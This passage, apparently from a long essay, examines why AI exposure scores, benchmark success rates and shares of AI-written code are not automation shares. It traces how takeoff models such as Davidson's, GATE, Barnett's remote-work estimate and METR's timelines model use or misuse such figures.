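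The AI judge ranked the models almost as human evaluations did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, even though it overstated their success by a factor of two or three. Language models that rate O\*NET tasks also tend to agree more on order than on level, but nobody has correct answers to compare their ratings with.

### Office tasks and tax returns

GDPval, a benchmark that Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, also compares AI's work with that of professionals. Its main score is the percentage of tasks on which expert graders think the AI's version is as good as the professional's or better. Mazeika and colleagues describe the tasks as kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. GDPval also has an automated grader, which agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with each other.

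The best model in the 2025 results won or tied about 47% of the comparisons. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, describe this as matching or outperforming "up to 47 percent of industry professionals". But the 47% is a share of comparisons, not of people, so a model could reach it by beating every professional on about half of their tasks and losing on the rest.

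When the Remote Labor Index came out the same year, its best score was 2.5%. The two tests cover different fields, but the length of the work could explain much of the gap. If a project consisted of five tasks, and AI had an independent 47% chance of doing each one well enough, it would complete the whole project only about 2% of the time:

$$0.47^5 \approx 0.02.$$

Real projects don't divide so neatly into tasks, and success on one task usually makes success on the next more likely. The calculation still shows how AI could do well on individual tasks, which exposure scores rate, and fail at most of the jobs clients pay for.

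Partial credit creates a similar gap, because work that earns most of the points on a grading rubric may save a colleague time, but someone still has to finish it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubric. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

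In the 2023 ratings, human raters judged that AI could speed up every task on the tax preparers' list. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark allows a rough comparison by testing agents on 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the rubric. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes on 10.8% of attempts.

Both results can be right. An agent that gets most of a return correct may halve the preparer's time, and the assignments include estates and international taxation, which many tax preparers rarely handle. But a 2023 exposure score of 100% didn't mean that AI could do all of this work alone, even three years later.

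### Why a success rate isn't an automation share

These tests come closer to measuring automation than ratings do, because the AI has to produce the work. In the Remote Labor Index, it has to complete whole projects well enough that a client would no longer need the freelancer. The results also change as AI improves. Fable 5.2 completed more than 16 times as many projects as the best agent at the benchmark's release, while the 2023 exposure scores of graphic designers and architects stayed the same.

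But the tests cover only a small, selected part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 AI benchmarks to O\*NET's list of 18,797 tasks and finds that they cover 924, or about 5%. The benchmarks reach 29 of the 36 computer and mathematical occupations but only 12 of the 89 occupations for doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners.

Let $v$ be the share of all work, by value, that a test represents, and $q$ the success rate on that work. The share of all work that AI could do, $A$, then lies between

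$$vq \le A \le vq + (1-v).$$

Even a perfect measurement of AI's success rate on a tenth of all paid work would leave the share it could do overall very uncertain. Suppose the Remote Labor Index represented that tenth. With a success rate of 41.3%, AI could do at least 4.1% of all work, if it could do nothing outside the test, and at most 94.1%, if it could do everything else.

The selection of projects could bias the results for or against AI, because it leaves out customer service and tutoring, where a person's presence may matter, as well as back-end programming, which AI does unusually well. The projects are also a fixed sample of past work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were asking for different services and combining tasks in new ways. The 240 projects will become less representative of the current market as AI takes over some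 kinds of project or creates demand for others.

Each project in the benchmark also comes with a complete brief and all the files. In ordinary jobs, much of the work is finding out what a client wants and noticing missing files. Someone did that work for all 240 projects before the AI started, so the success rate doesn't include it.

The automation rate counts every project equally. If nine projects are worth \$100 each and one is worth \$2,100, an AI that completes only the nine cheaper ones has an automation rate of 90% but has done 30% of the work by value. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also report the dollar value of the projects each agent completes, which would be a better input for a growth model. Weighting by hours might change the result less, because success rates didn't fall as projects got longer for the three models that the Center for AI Safety examined. In programming, by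 contrast, longer tasks tend to be harder for AI.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much would be saved across all the projects if each went to the cheapest human or AI able to complete it. If two projects cost \$200 each from a freelancer, and AI can complete only one of them, at \$50 per attempt, the total falls from \$400 to \$250, a saving of 37.5%. This assumes the client knows in advance which attempt will fail. A client who has to try AI on both pays \$300 and saves 25%, before the cost of checking the results.

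The headline rate also leaves out the work of checking the AI's output. Evaluators in the benchmark can compare that output with the professional's version to spot unacceptable work, but a client using AI instead of a professional would have to check it without that version.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment data cover far more of the economy than these tests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly payroll records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. The records include millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and compared employment by age.

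From late 2022 to September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6% to 9%. The main estimate controls for anything that affects a whole firm at once, such as a fall in its sales. It shows that employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to young workers in less exposed ones. Pay hardly changed.

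A relative fall of 16% doesn't mean that 16% of the jobs disappeared. If employment in exposed occupations fell by 6% and employment in the comparison group grew by 12%, the relative fall would be

$$1 - \frac{0.94}{1.12} \approx 0.16.$$

More than half of the gap would then come from growth elsewhere.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Claude usage data to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI (automation) from those in which they mostly work with it (augmentation). Young workers' employment fell in the first group and grew in the second. This supports treating automation and augmentation as different, although the usage data are a rough guide to which one is happening. An exposure score that combines the two would group occupations where young workers' employment fell with occupations where it grew.

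### Decline before ChatGPT

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) dispute that the decline became visible around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the timing usually cited as evidence that AI caused it. They combined monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 with employment figures to estimate the probability that a worker in a given occupation and state is claiming benefits.

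This risk began to rise in exposed occupations in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the risk levelled off instead of rising faster. GitHub's Copilot, an earlier AI tool for programmers, came out in June 2022, but it can't explain the same early increase among office workers and engineers.

Frank and colleagues point to interest rates as a more likely cause. The US Federal Reserve began raising them eight months before ChatGPT's release, and the gap in unemployment risk between more and less exposed occupations follows the rate closely. In a model without interest rates, exposure appears to have a large and highly significant effect after the release. Once the model allows exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, the effect is no longer significant and explains less than 0.1% of the variation.

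Unemployment claims miss many recent graduates, because people who have never had a job often can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined the LinkedIn profiles of about 10.6 million people. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, but this gap also opened before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. After the release, graduates whose courses covered more of the skills that language models affect found work faster. They also earned more in their first jobs if they entered highly exposed occupations.

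These results weaken the case that AI caused the decline, but they don't rule it out. The claims data divide workers into only 22 broad occupational groups, so a fall in employment in one occupation may not show up in its group's average. In a few states, including California and Washington, unemployment risk in computer occupations rose after the release. The payroll study controls for conditions at each firm, which addresses part of the interest-rate problem because higher rates hit some firms harder than others. But firms facing higher rates may still have cut junior office jobs first.

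### A score that changes as AI improves

Most employment studies use a fixed exposure score, so they can't show whether jobs change when AI becomes able to do more of the work. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, built a score for each of four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. They date the start of widespread use at work to March 2023 for chatbots, January 2025 for reasoning models and January 2026 for agents.

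They had a language model divide 19,281 O\*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks. Preparing a tax return, for example, includes collecting documents, calculating income and authorising the return. Models from three companies then rated every subtask at each stage. For a whole task, the ratings give the percentage of time that AI could save, $A$; the percentage of the task that AI could complete to a professional standard without a person, $B$; and the percentage on which people keep an advantage, $C$, for reasons such as trust or legal authority. The score is

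$$E = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[A + B + (100 - C)\right].$$

The second rating, $B$, is a language model's opinion of almost exactly what a share of potential automation would measure. Averaging it with the other two ratings removes that meaning. For example, a task with $A = 60$, $B = 50$ and $C = 60$ scores 50, and so does a task with $A = 90$, $B = 0$ and $C = 40$, which AI can speed up greatly but can't do any part of alone.

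Dominski and colleagues compared changes in this score with changes in employment from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, using the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of workers. Occupations whose exposure rose more didn't lose a statistically significant number of jobs overall. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every 12 points or so that exposure rose on the 100-point scale (one standard deviation of the increase). The fall was only 3% to 5% over three-year periods ending in 2025. They found no such pattern between 2017 and 2022.

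The losses came mainly from office and customer service jobs and from young people without a degree. Technical occupations, where AI's abilities advanced most, contributed little. Unemployment among young workers didn't rise, which suggests that firms hired fewer of them instead of laying people off. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

This partly reconciles the other two studies. A fall in hiring can reduce young people's employment without adding to unemployment claims, and the LinkedIn data on graduates don't cover young people without degrees. The largest declines also appear in 2026, after the other two studies' data end. Remote work remains a competing explanation, because controlling for how common it was in each occupation reduces the estimated decline by up to half. Dominski and colleagues don't claim to have found the causal effect of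 AI.

The results also depend on the version of the score and the period. Lund and colleagues report that an earlier version of the study, which ended in early 2025, found lower employment and higher unemployment overall in highly exposed occupations. The 2026 version finds neither pattern.

### Combining scores to predict unemployment

Several scores together may predict employment outcomes better than one. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Frank and colleagues combined five exposure measures, including Frey and Osborne's probabilities and the 2023 task ratings. No single score predicted unemployment risk well. A combination that gave more weight to the most informative scores explained 29.8% of the differences between occupations. Adding this combination to a model that already included education, skills and region raised the share explained by 18 percentage points, to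 75.5%.

The scores work better together because they are only weakly correlated, so each adds information that the others lack. The combination can help predict unemployment, but it is not a fraction of tasks, because the scores measure different things in different units.

An exposure score can predict unemployment well for reasons unrelated to AI. Frank and colleagues (2026) found that unemployment risk is typically 20% to 80% lower in occupations with high exposure to language models than in those with low exposure, partly because low-exposure jobs in construction and grounds maintenance are seasonal. A score that separates office work from outdoor work would therefore have predicted unemployment well even in 2015, when language models could do almost no work of either kind.

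### Where effects fall and how much AI does

If employment falls more in occupations with high scores, and other explanations don't account for it, the scores contain real information about where AI's effects are appearing. They might help a government decide which occupations to watch or where to offer retraining. They still don't measure how much of the work AI does. Suppose the change in employment in occupation $j$ is related to its exposure $e_j$ by

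$$\Delta_j = a - b\,e_j.$$

If every score were halved, the estimate of $b$ would double and the predictions would stay the same. Employment data therefore can't show whether the original scores or the halved ones are closer to the true automation share.

Computer and mathematical occupations have an exposure of 74% on the main measure used by Frank and colleagues, 94% in Anthropic's version of the 2023 ratings, and 33% on observed exposure. Frank and colleagues repeated their analysis with several other scores, including one based on Claude usage, and found the same timing each time. Because the result doesn't depend on the choice of score, we can't use it to tell which exposure level is right.

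The size of an employment change doesn't show the automation share either. If AI halves the time every task in a job takes, and customers buy no more than before, firms need half as many workers even though AI does none of the tasks alone. If AI takes over half of the work and lower prices double sales, employment stays the same. Firms may also hire fewer people because they expect AI to improve, before it has taken over any of their work.

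Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink make a similar distinction for their index of how easily AI could learn each task. They say the index indicates where pressure on jobs may concentrate, but that net employment also depends on how many tasks AI actually takes over, whether the savings cover the cost of training it, and how demand responds to lower prices.

An exposure score for robots can track changes in employment without measuring the share of tasks that robots do. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), jobs with more exposure to robots have had larger declines in wages and employment over the past 50 years. Scores for language models have a much shorter record. By the same index, robots can now do three quarters of physical tasks, which take up 34% of US working hours, though mostly in limited settings. But robots are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job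 tasks, and if prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

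## How takeoff arguments have used exposure figures

A takeoff model needs an automation share that rises as AI improves. In Davidson's model, this is the share of cognitive tasks that AI "could readily" automate, weighted by each task's economic value in 2020. Davidson asks how long that share would take to go from 20% to 100%.

### Davidson's scale

AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the necessary engineering and reorganisation, and could finish within a year if they prioritised it. Organisations can readily automate the task if they also have enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does it. Neither definition requires them to have made the change already. "Cognitive" covers anything that people could in principle do remotely or that the brain does, so it includes parts of physical jobs, such as a plumber making sense of what they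 see.

Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. The world produces about \$100 trillion a year, and about half of that goes to workers, so AI at 20% could add roughly \$10 trillion a year.

The model ties these shares to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks would take $10^{32}$ operations to train with 2020 algorithms, and AI able to perform all of them would take $10^{36}$, or 10,000 times as much. Davidson considers a gap of anywhere from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's post on the main takeaways, explains that the thresholds in between are interpolated.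 With the best-guess gap, the model's code puts the 50% threshold at about $10^{33.7}$ operations. Going from 20% to 50% therefore takes about 50 times as much effective compute, and going from 50% to 100% takes about 190 times as much again.

Davidson estimates the gap mainly by comparing different AI models and different brains. GPT-3's training run used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might take AI from 20% to 100% of tasks. That suggests a gap of about 100,000 times in training compute, while differences in brain size suggest about 100 times.

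Davidson does take one piece of evidence from exposure research. He cites the finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that machine learning could automate some tasks in most occupations but all tasks in few, and that firms usually have to redesign jobs to benefit. If partial automation usually requires this redesign, AI that can take over a fifth of the work without much reorganisation may be only slightly weaker than AI that can take over all of it. Davidson treats this as a reason to expect a smaller gap between the two. This is a careful use of exposure data, because it relies on how tasks fit together within jobs and doesn't turn a score into a percentage of work automated.

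Davidson expects that, without help from AI, effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold gap would take eight years to cross. AI that speeds up its own development shortens this. Across simulations with different assumptions, the median crossing time is about three years, and 80% of results fall between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

Some summaries of the report restate its scale as a share of jobs, so that takeoff begins when AI can do 20% of all jobs. But AI could reach the 20% line by being able to do a fifth of the work in every job, without being able to do any job completely. Anyone waiting for a fifth of jobs to become fully automatable could then miss the start of takeoff.

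### Putting exposure scores on the scale

The averages from the 2023 task ratings seem to show where AI stands on this scale, as does the average for observed Claude use, which Mouchel and colleagues put at 0.067 per task. The last column of the table applies Davidson's conversion of about \$0.5 trillion a year per percentage point.

| Figure | Percentage | Apparent position | What AI could readily add each year |
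|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's own estimate for 2023 | Under 1% | Far below the starting line | Under \$0.5 trillion |
| Average observed Claude use | 6.7% | Below the starting line | \$3.4 trillion |
| Alpha | 14% | Below the starting line | \$7 trillion |
| Beta | About 30% | Past the starting line | \$15 trillion |
| Zeta | About 50% | Well past the starting line | \$25 trillion |

Davidson's own estimate is based on the size of the AI market, which analysts put at \$10 billion to \$100 billion a year. Davidson acknowledges that AI may add more to the economy than its makers earn, but AI would have to add about \$500 billion a year to reach even 1%.

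The choice of figure also matters at the low end. In the model, once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential and spending accelerates. Even the lowest exposure figure, the average for Claude use, would put AI past that point.

None of the four exposure figures is a position on Davidson's scale. They cover physical tasks as well as cognitive ones, and O\*NET can't supply the right denominator, because a single O\*NET task can include both work that Davidson's definition counts as cognitive and work that it doesn't. Repairing a pipe, for example, is one entry in a task list, but it involves both diagnosing the leak, which is cognitive, and turning the wrench, which isn't.

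The averages also give a rare, badly paid occupation as much weight as a common, well-paid one. Since exposure tends to rise with pay, weighting by economic value would probably raise the averages. Counting only tasks that AI could do instead of people would lower them, perhaps greatly, because alpha, beta and zeta all count tasks that AI helps people do faster, and the Claude figure counts work that people do with Claude at half weight or more. These corrections have opposite effects, and nobody has measured the most important one, so no simple adjustment can turn an exposure score into a position on the scale.

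Someone who read exposure as automation would conclude from Davidson's report that takeoff had already begun and would be slow. When Davidson wrote it, the largest training run had used about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If that AI could already automate 20% of cognitive work, and automating all of it took $10^{36}$ operations, the gap between the two would be about 11.5 orders of magnitude instead of 4. At half an order of magnitude a year, closing it would take 23 years instead of eight. If the same reader kept the report's median of three years instead, they would have expected AI to be able to automate all cognitive work by about early 2026.

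How much AI can already automate also affects Davidson's published results. His simulations discard combinations of assumptions under which AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Discarding them lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, which makes takeoff faster. If the limit for the economy were 30% instead of 1%, the simulations would keep many of the wider gaps that Davidson rejected.

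No published takeoff model appears to use an average exposure score to place the present on its scale. The models below use exposure figures more loosely or not at all.

### How GATE sets its automation curve

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how investment in AI leads to automation, how automation raises output, and how some of that output pays for more AI. Let $f_0$ be the share of tasks automated at the start, $T$ the effective compute needed to automate every task, and $C_0$ the level at which the share begins to rise. Between $C_0$ and $T$, the automation share is

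$$f(C) = f_0 + (1-f_0)\,\frac{\log(C/C_0)}{\log(T/C_0)}.$$

By default, $f_0$ is 10%, $C_0$ is about $10^{30.5}$ operations and $T$ is $10^{36.5}$. The share is 55% halfway between $C_0$ and $T$, measured in orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI chose the 10% figure so that spending on computing in the model would match actual spending as a share of the economy, and did not derive it from task ratings. Epoch also cites research by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that automation had changed the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. The figure therefore appears to include decades of automation by ordinary computers, and it covers all work. It doesn't contradict Davidson's estimate of under 1%, which covers only AI and cognitive tasks.

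Epoch AI draws on exposure research to choose $C_0$, the level of training compute at which automation picks up. It acknowledges having "only weak evidence" for this choice, and cites Eloundou and colleagues on the potential for substantial exposure over the next decade and Davidson on substantial automation. A decade of growth at recent rates would raise training compute by about five orders of magnitude, to roughly $10^{30.5}$, and Epoch AI sets $C_0$ at that level.

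This is a loose use of the ratings, which concern time saved. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict that AI would begin replacing people after ten years of growth in compute. But using the ratings this way does limited harm, because Epoch AI takes no percentage from them and lets users try a wide range of values for the gap.

A user could still make the substitution error by using an exposure score as $f_0$. An alpha of 14% would fall within the recommended range of 5% to 20% and would raise the automation share at the halfway point only from 55% to 57%. A beta of 30% would fall outside the range and raise the share to 65%.

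GATE also does not model AI helping people work faster, which most exposure scores count. Epoch AI uses "intensive margin" to mean running more AI workers on tasks that AI already does, not people working faster with better software. In GATE, people do a task without AI until AI can take it over, so a tool that halves the time every task takes but replaces nobody has no direct effect on the automation share.

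### The tasks people can do remotely

Matthew Barnett, in an essay for Epoch AI, asks what would happen to the economy if AI automated all remote work. He used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify each O\*NET task by whether people could do it entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. The model classified about 34% of tasks as doable this way.

GPT-4's average beta in the 2023 ratings was also 0.34, but this is a coincidence. Beta gives credit for time that a language model could save, while Barnett's figure includes every remote task, however badly AI did it at the time. Barnett uses the figure to set the size of a hypothetical change, which is a legitimate use of a task list, and doesn't say that AI could automate 34% of tasks now.

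Barnett's estimate also shows how much the share of remote work depends on whether one counts tasks or jobs. The economists Dingel and Neiman had found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. In Barnett's data, the five most important tasks can all be done remotely in only about 13% of occupations. Barnett suggests that Dingel and Neiman were asking what people could do at home during a pandemic, when standards were looser. A doctor's video appointment might count as remote work in an emergency but be a poor substitute for an examination in normal times.

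To get from tasks to output, Barnett uses a standard production function,

$$Y = A\left[\alpha R^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},$$

where $R$ is remote labour, $N$ is other labour, $A$ is the level of technology and $\alpha$ is the share of remote work (unrelated to the alpha of the task ratings). The parameter $\rho$ determines the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which is high if more remote work can easily make up for a shortage of other work. Barnett assumes that AI multiplies remote labour by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the displaced workers move to jobs that AI can't do remotely.

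With a pessimistic elasticity of 0.5, output roughly doubles. However many AI workers there are, it can't rise above

$$\frac{n}{1-\alpha}$$

times its original level, where $n$ is the factor by which the non-remote workforce grows. If 17 of every 100 workers join the 66 already doing other work, $n$ is about 1.26 and the limit is about 1.9. With an optimistic elasticity of 10, output grows more than tenfold.

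The weak point is that 34%, the value used for $\alpha$, is a share of tasks, while the formula needs a share of economic value. The 37% of jobs that Dingel and Neiman found could be done from home accounted for 46% of wages, which suggests that remote work is worth more than its share of tasks. Using 46% for $\alpha$, with the same number of workers changing jobs, would raise the pessimistic limit from 1.9 to 2.3.

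The elasticity matters far more. Barnett based the optimistic value partly on the pandemic, when about a third of US workers moved to remote work and GDP fell by only about 9%. The work that moved was presumably the easiest to do from home, so the episode is weak evidence of how well a thousand times as much remote work could make up for a shortage of nurses or builders.

### Low growth forecasts and fast takeoff

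Sceptics sometimes mistakenly cite low growth forecasts, such as Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, as evidence against fast takeoff. Davidson asks how quickly AI would move from 20% to 100% once it had become much more capable. Acemoglu's forecast can't show that this would be slow, because it keeps the share of exposed tasks at its 2023 level for the whole decade and so leaves out improvements in what AI can do.

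Acemoglu's forecast and Davidson's model could both be right, because they address different questions. Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks. Even if AI fully automated those tasks, and they were all cognitive, the share would be below the 6% at which investors in Davidson's model recognize AI's potential. The forecast would then describe an economy before takeoff and would not indicate how long takeoff would last.

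Evidence of slow adoption is more relevant to when AI's effects appear. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects AI's capabilities to go from 20% to 100% of tasks in about three years, but its actual use to take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95%, provided that people keep AI under control. New technologies usually take decades to affect GDP growth noticeably, and workers and organisations may resist them. A sceptic who uses the costs in Acemoglu's formula to argue that the economy will change slowly therefore has a reasonable case, and Davidson partly agrees.

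Slow economic growth is weaker evidence that AI's capabilities are improving slowly. Davidson gives a probability of about 15% that AI will be adding less than \$3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first becomes able to disempower humanity. This could happen if companies keep their best systems for AI research, or if the rest of the economy has not had time to adopt them.

### AI research and the share of code written by AI

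The speed of takeoff may depend most on the share of AI research tasks that is automated. The model in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. When AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the general economy, Davidson expects it to have automated 20% to 40% of those in AI research, making that research about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. In the simulations, automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

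People often use the share of a company's code that AI writes as a sign of how far this process has gone. Like an exposure score, that share doesn't measure how much of people's work AI has taken over. Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day still writes 100, and AI now writes another 700. AI writes 87.5% of the code, but it has taken over none of the work the engineer used to do.

The size of the increase in this example is realistic. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. AI surely wrote some code that people would otherwise have written, but the AI-written share doesn't show how much. AI-written code may also be longer than necessary, and some of it is extra tests or small tools that nobody would have written by hand. A line counts as AI-written even if a person decided what it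 should do and spent an hour checking it.

Coding is also only part of research. If it takes up half of researchers' time and AI takes over 90% of it, the automation share is 45%. Researchers could then do about 1.8 times as much, if they spent the time they saved on the same mix of work:

$$\frac{1}{1-0.45} \approx 1.8.$$

Reading the 90% as the automation share of all research would give a factor of 10.

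### Estimating the share from researchers' output

A better starting point than exposure scores is how much more researchers get done with AI. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, assumes in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of AI research and development by January 2026. METR describes its inputs as "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around, and it uses no exposure scores.

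In the model, the automation share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Raising the share from 50% to 73% takes about 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. A simplified calculation of how much the starting share matters uses the middle of METR's range for the curve's steepness and assumes effective compute keeps growing at METR's initial rate of about 13-fold a year.

| Automation share in January 2026 | Implied increase in researchers' output | Years until AI automates 99% |
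|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 times | 6.3 |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.1 |
| 90%, if someone used the share of code | 10 times | 2.7 |

Varying the starting share across METR's range moves the date of 99% automation by just over a year, while using the share of code instead would bring it forward by at least another two years. METR's full model, in which the growth of effective compute changes over time, gives a median date in 2032. METR's starting share is a guess, but a defensible one, because the result doesn't depend on it very much.

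METR's model can mislead by counting assistance as automation. It uses the formula $1/(1-f)$ to link the automation share $f$ to the factor by which researchers' output rises. If AI doubles output only by halving the time people spend on each task, the formula gives an automation share of 50%, although the true share is zero.

METR suggests several ways to replace the guess with data. Researchers could compare work done with and without AI in randomised trials, ask staff at AI companies how much more they get done with AI, or study records of coding agents at work. The last method comes closest to measuring automation, because researchers can judge which tasks the agents completed and how long those tasks would have taken a person.

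Asking staff is easier but less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development section of an Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. By METR's formula, an automation share of 80% would let the same researchers do five times as much.

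### Time horizons and acceleration at Anthropic

Newer takeoff arguments often start from what AI agents can complete. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

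METR's time horizon avoids two problems with exposure scores. The AI has to finish the task itself, so helping a person doesn't count, and the result can keep rising as AI improves. But a time horizon isn't a share of a total amount of work. Suppose tasks shorter than 27 hours take up 90% of working time in one laboratory and 40% in another. An AI system with a 27-hour time horizon could take over far more of the work in the first laboratory, but its time horizon is the same in both. To calculate an automation share, a researcher would also need to know how reliable the AI has to be, since a 50% success rate is too low for many uses. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have answers that are easy to check, so they leave out much of the work of choosing what to investigate.

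A forecast can depend mostly on how it gets from time horizons to automation. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding, and it uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this will take. According to METR, changing only the assumption about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last could move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR left time horizons out of its simpler model partly for this reason. The *AI Futures Model* also puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the project's previous model did, largely because it assumes that partial automation speeds up AI research less.

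In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with research. For a takeoff argument, this is more direct evidence than any exposure score or share of code, because it concerns the pace of progress.

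A doubling of research output is compatible with very different automation shares. Setting the formula $1/(1-f)$ equal to two gives a share $f$ of 50%, but the formula applies to researchers' labour, and progress also depends on computing power for experiments. In METR's simpler model, research output rises with labour raised to an exponent of at most 0.35. At 0.35, AI would have to multiply labour by about seven to double output through labour alone, which corresponds to a share of 86%. At 0.2, it would have to multiply labour by 32, for a share of 97%. The share could also be zero if AI only helped people work faster.

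The assessment also leaves out progress on work that is hard to specify or score, where people may keep an advantage for longer. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than from extra computing power or staff.
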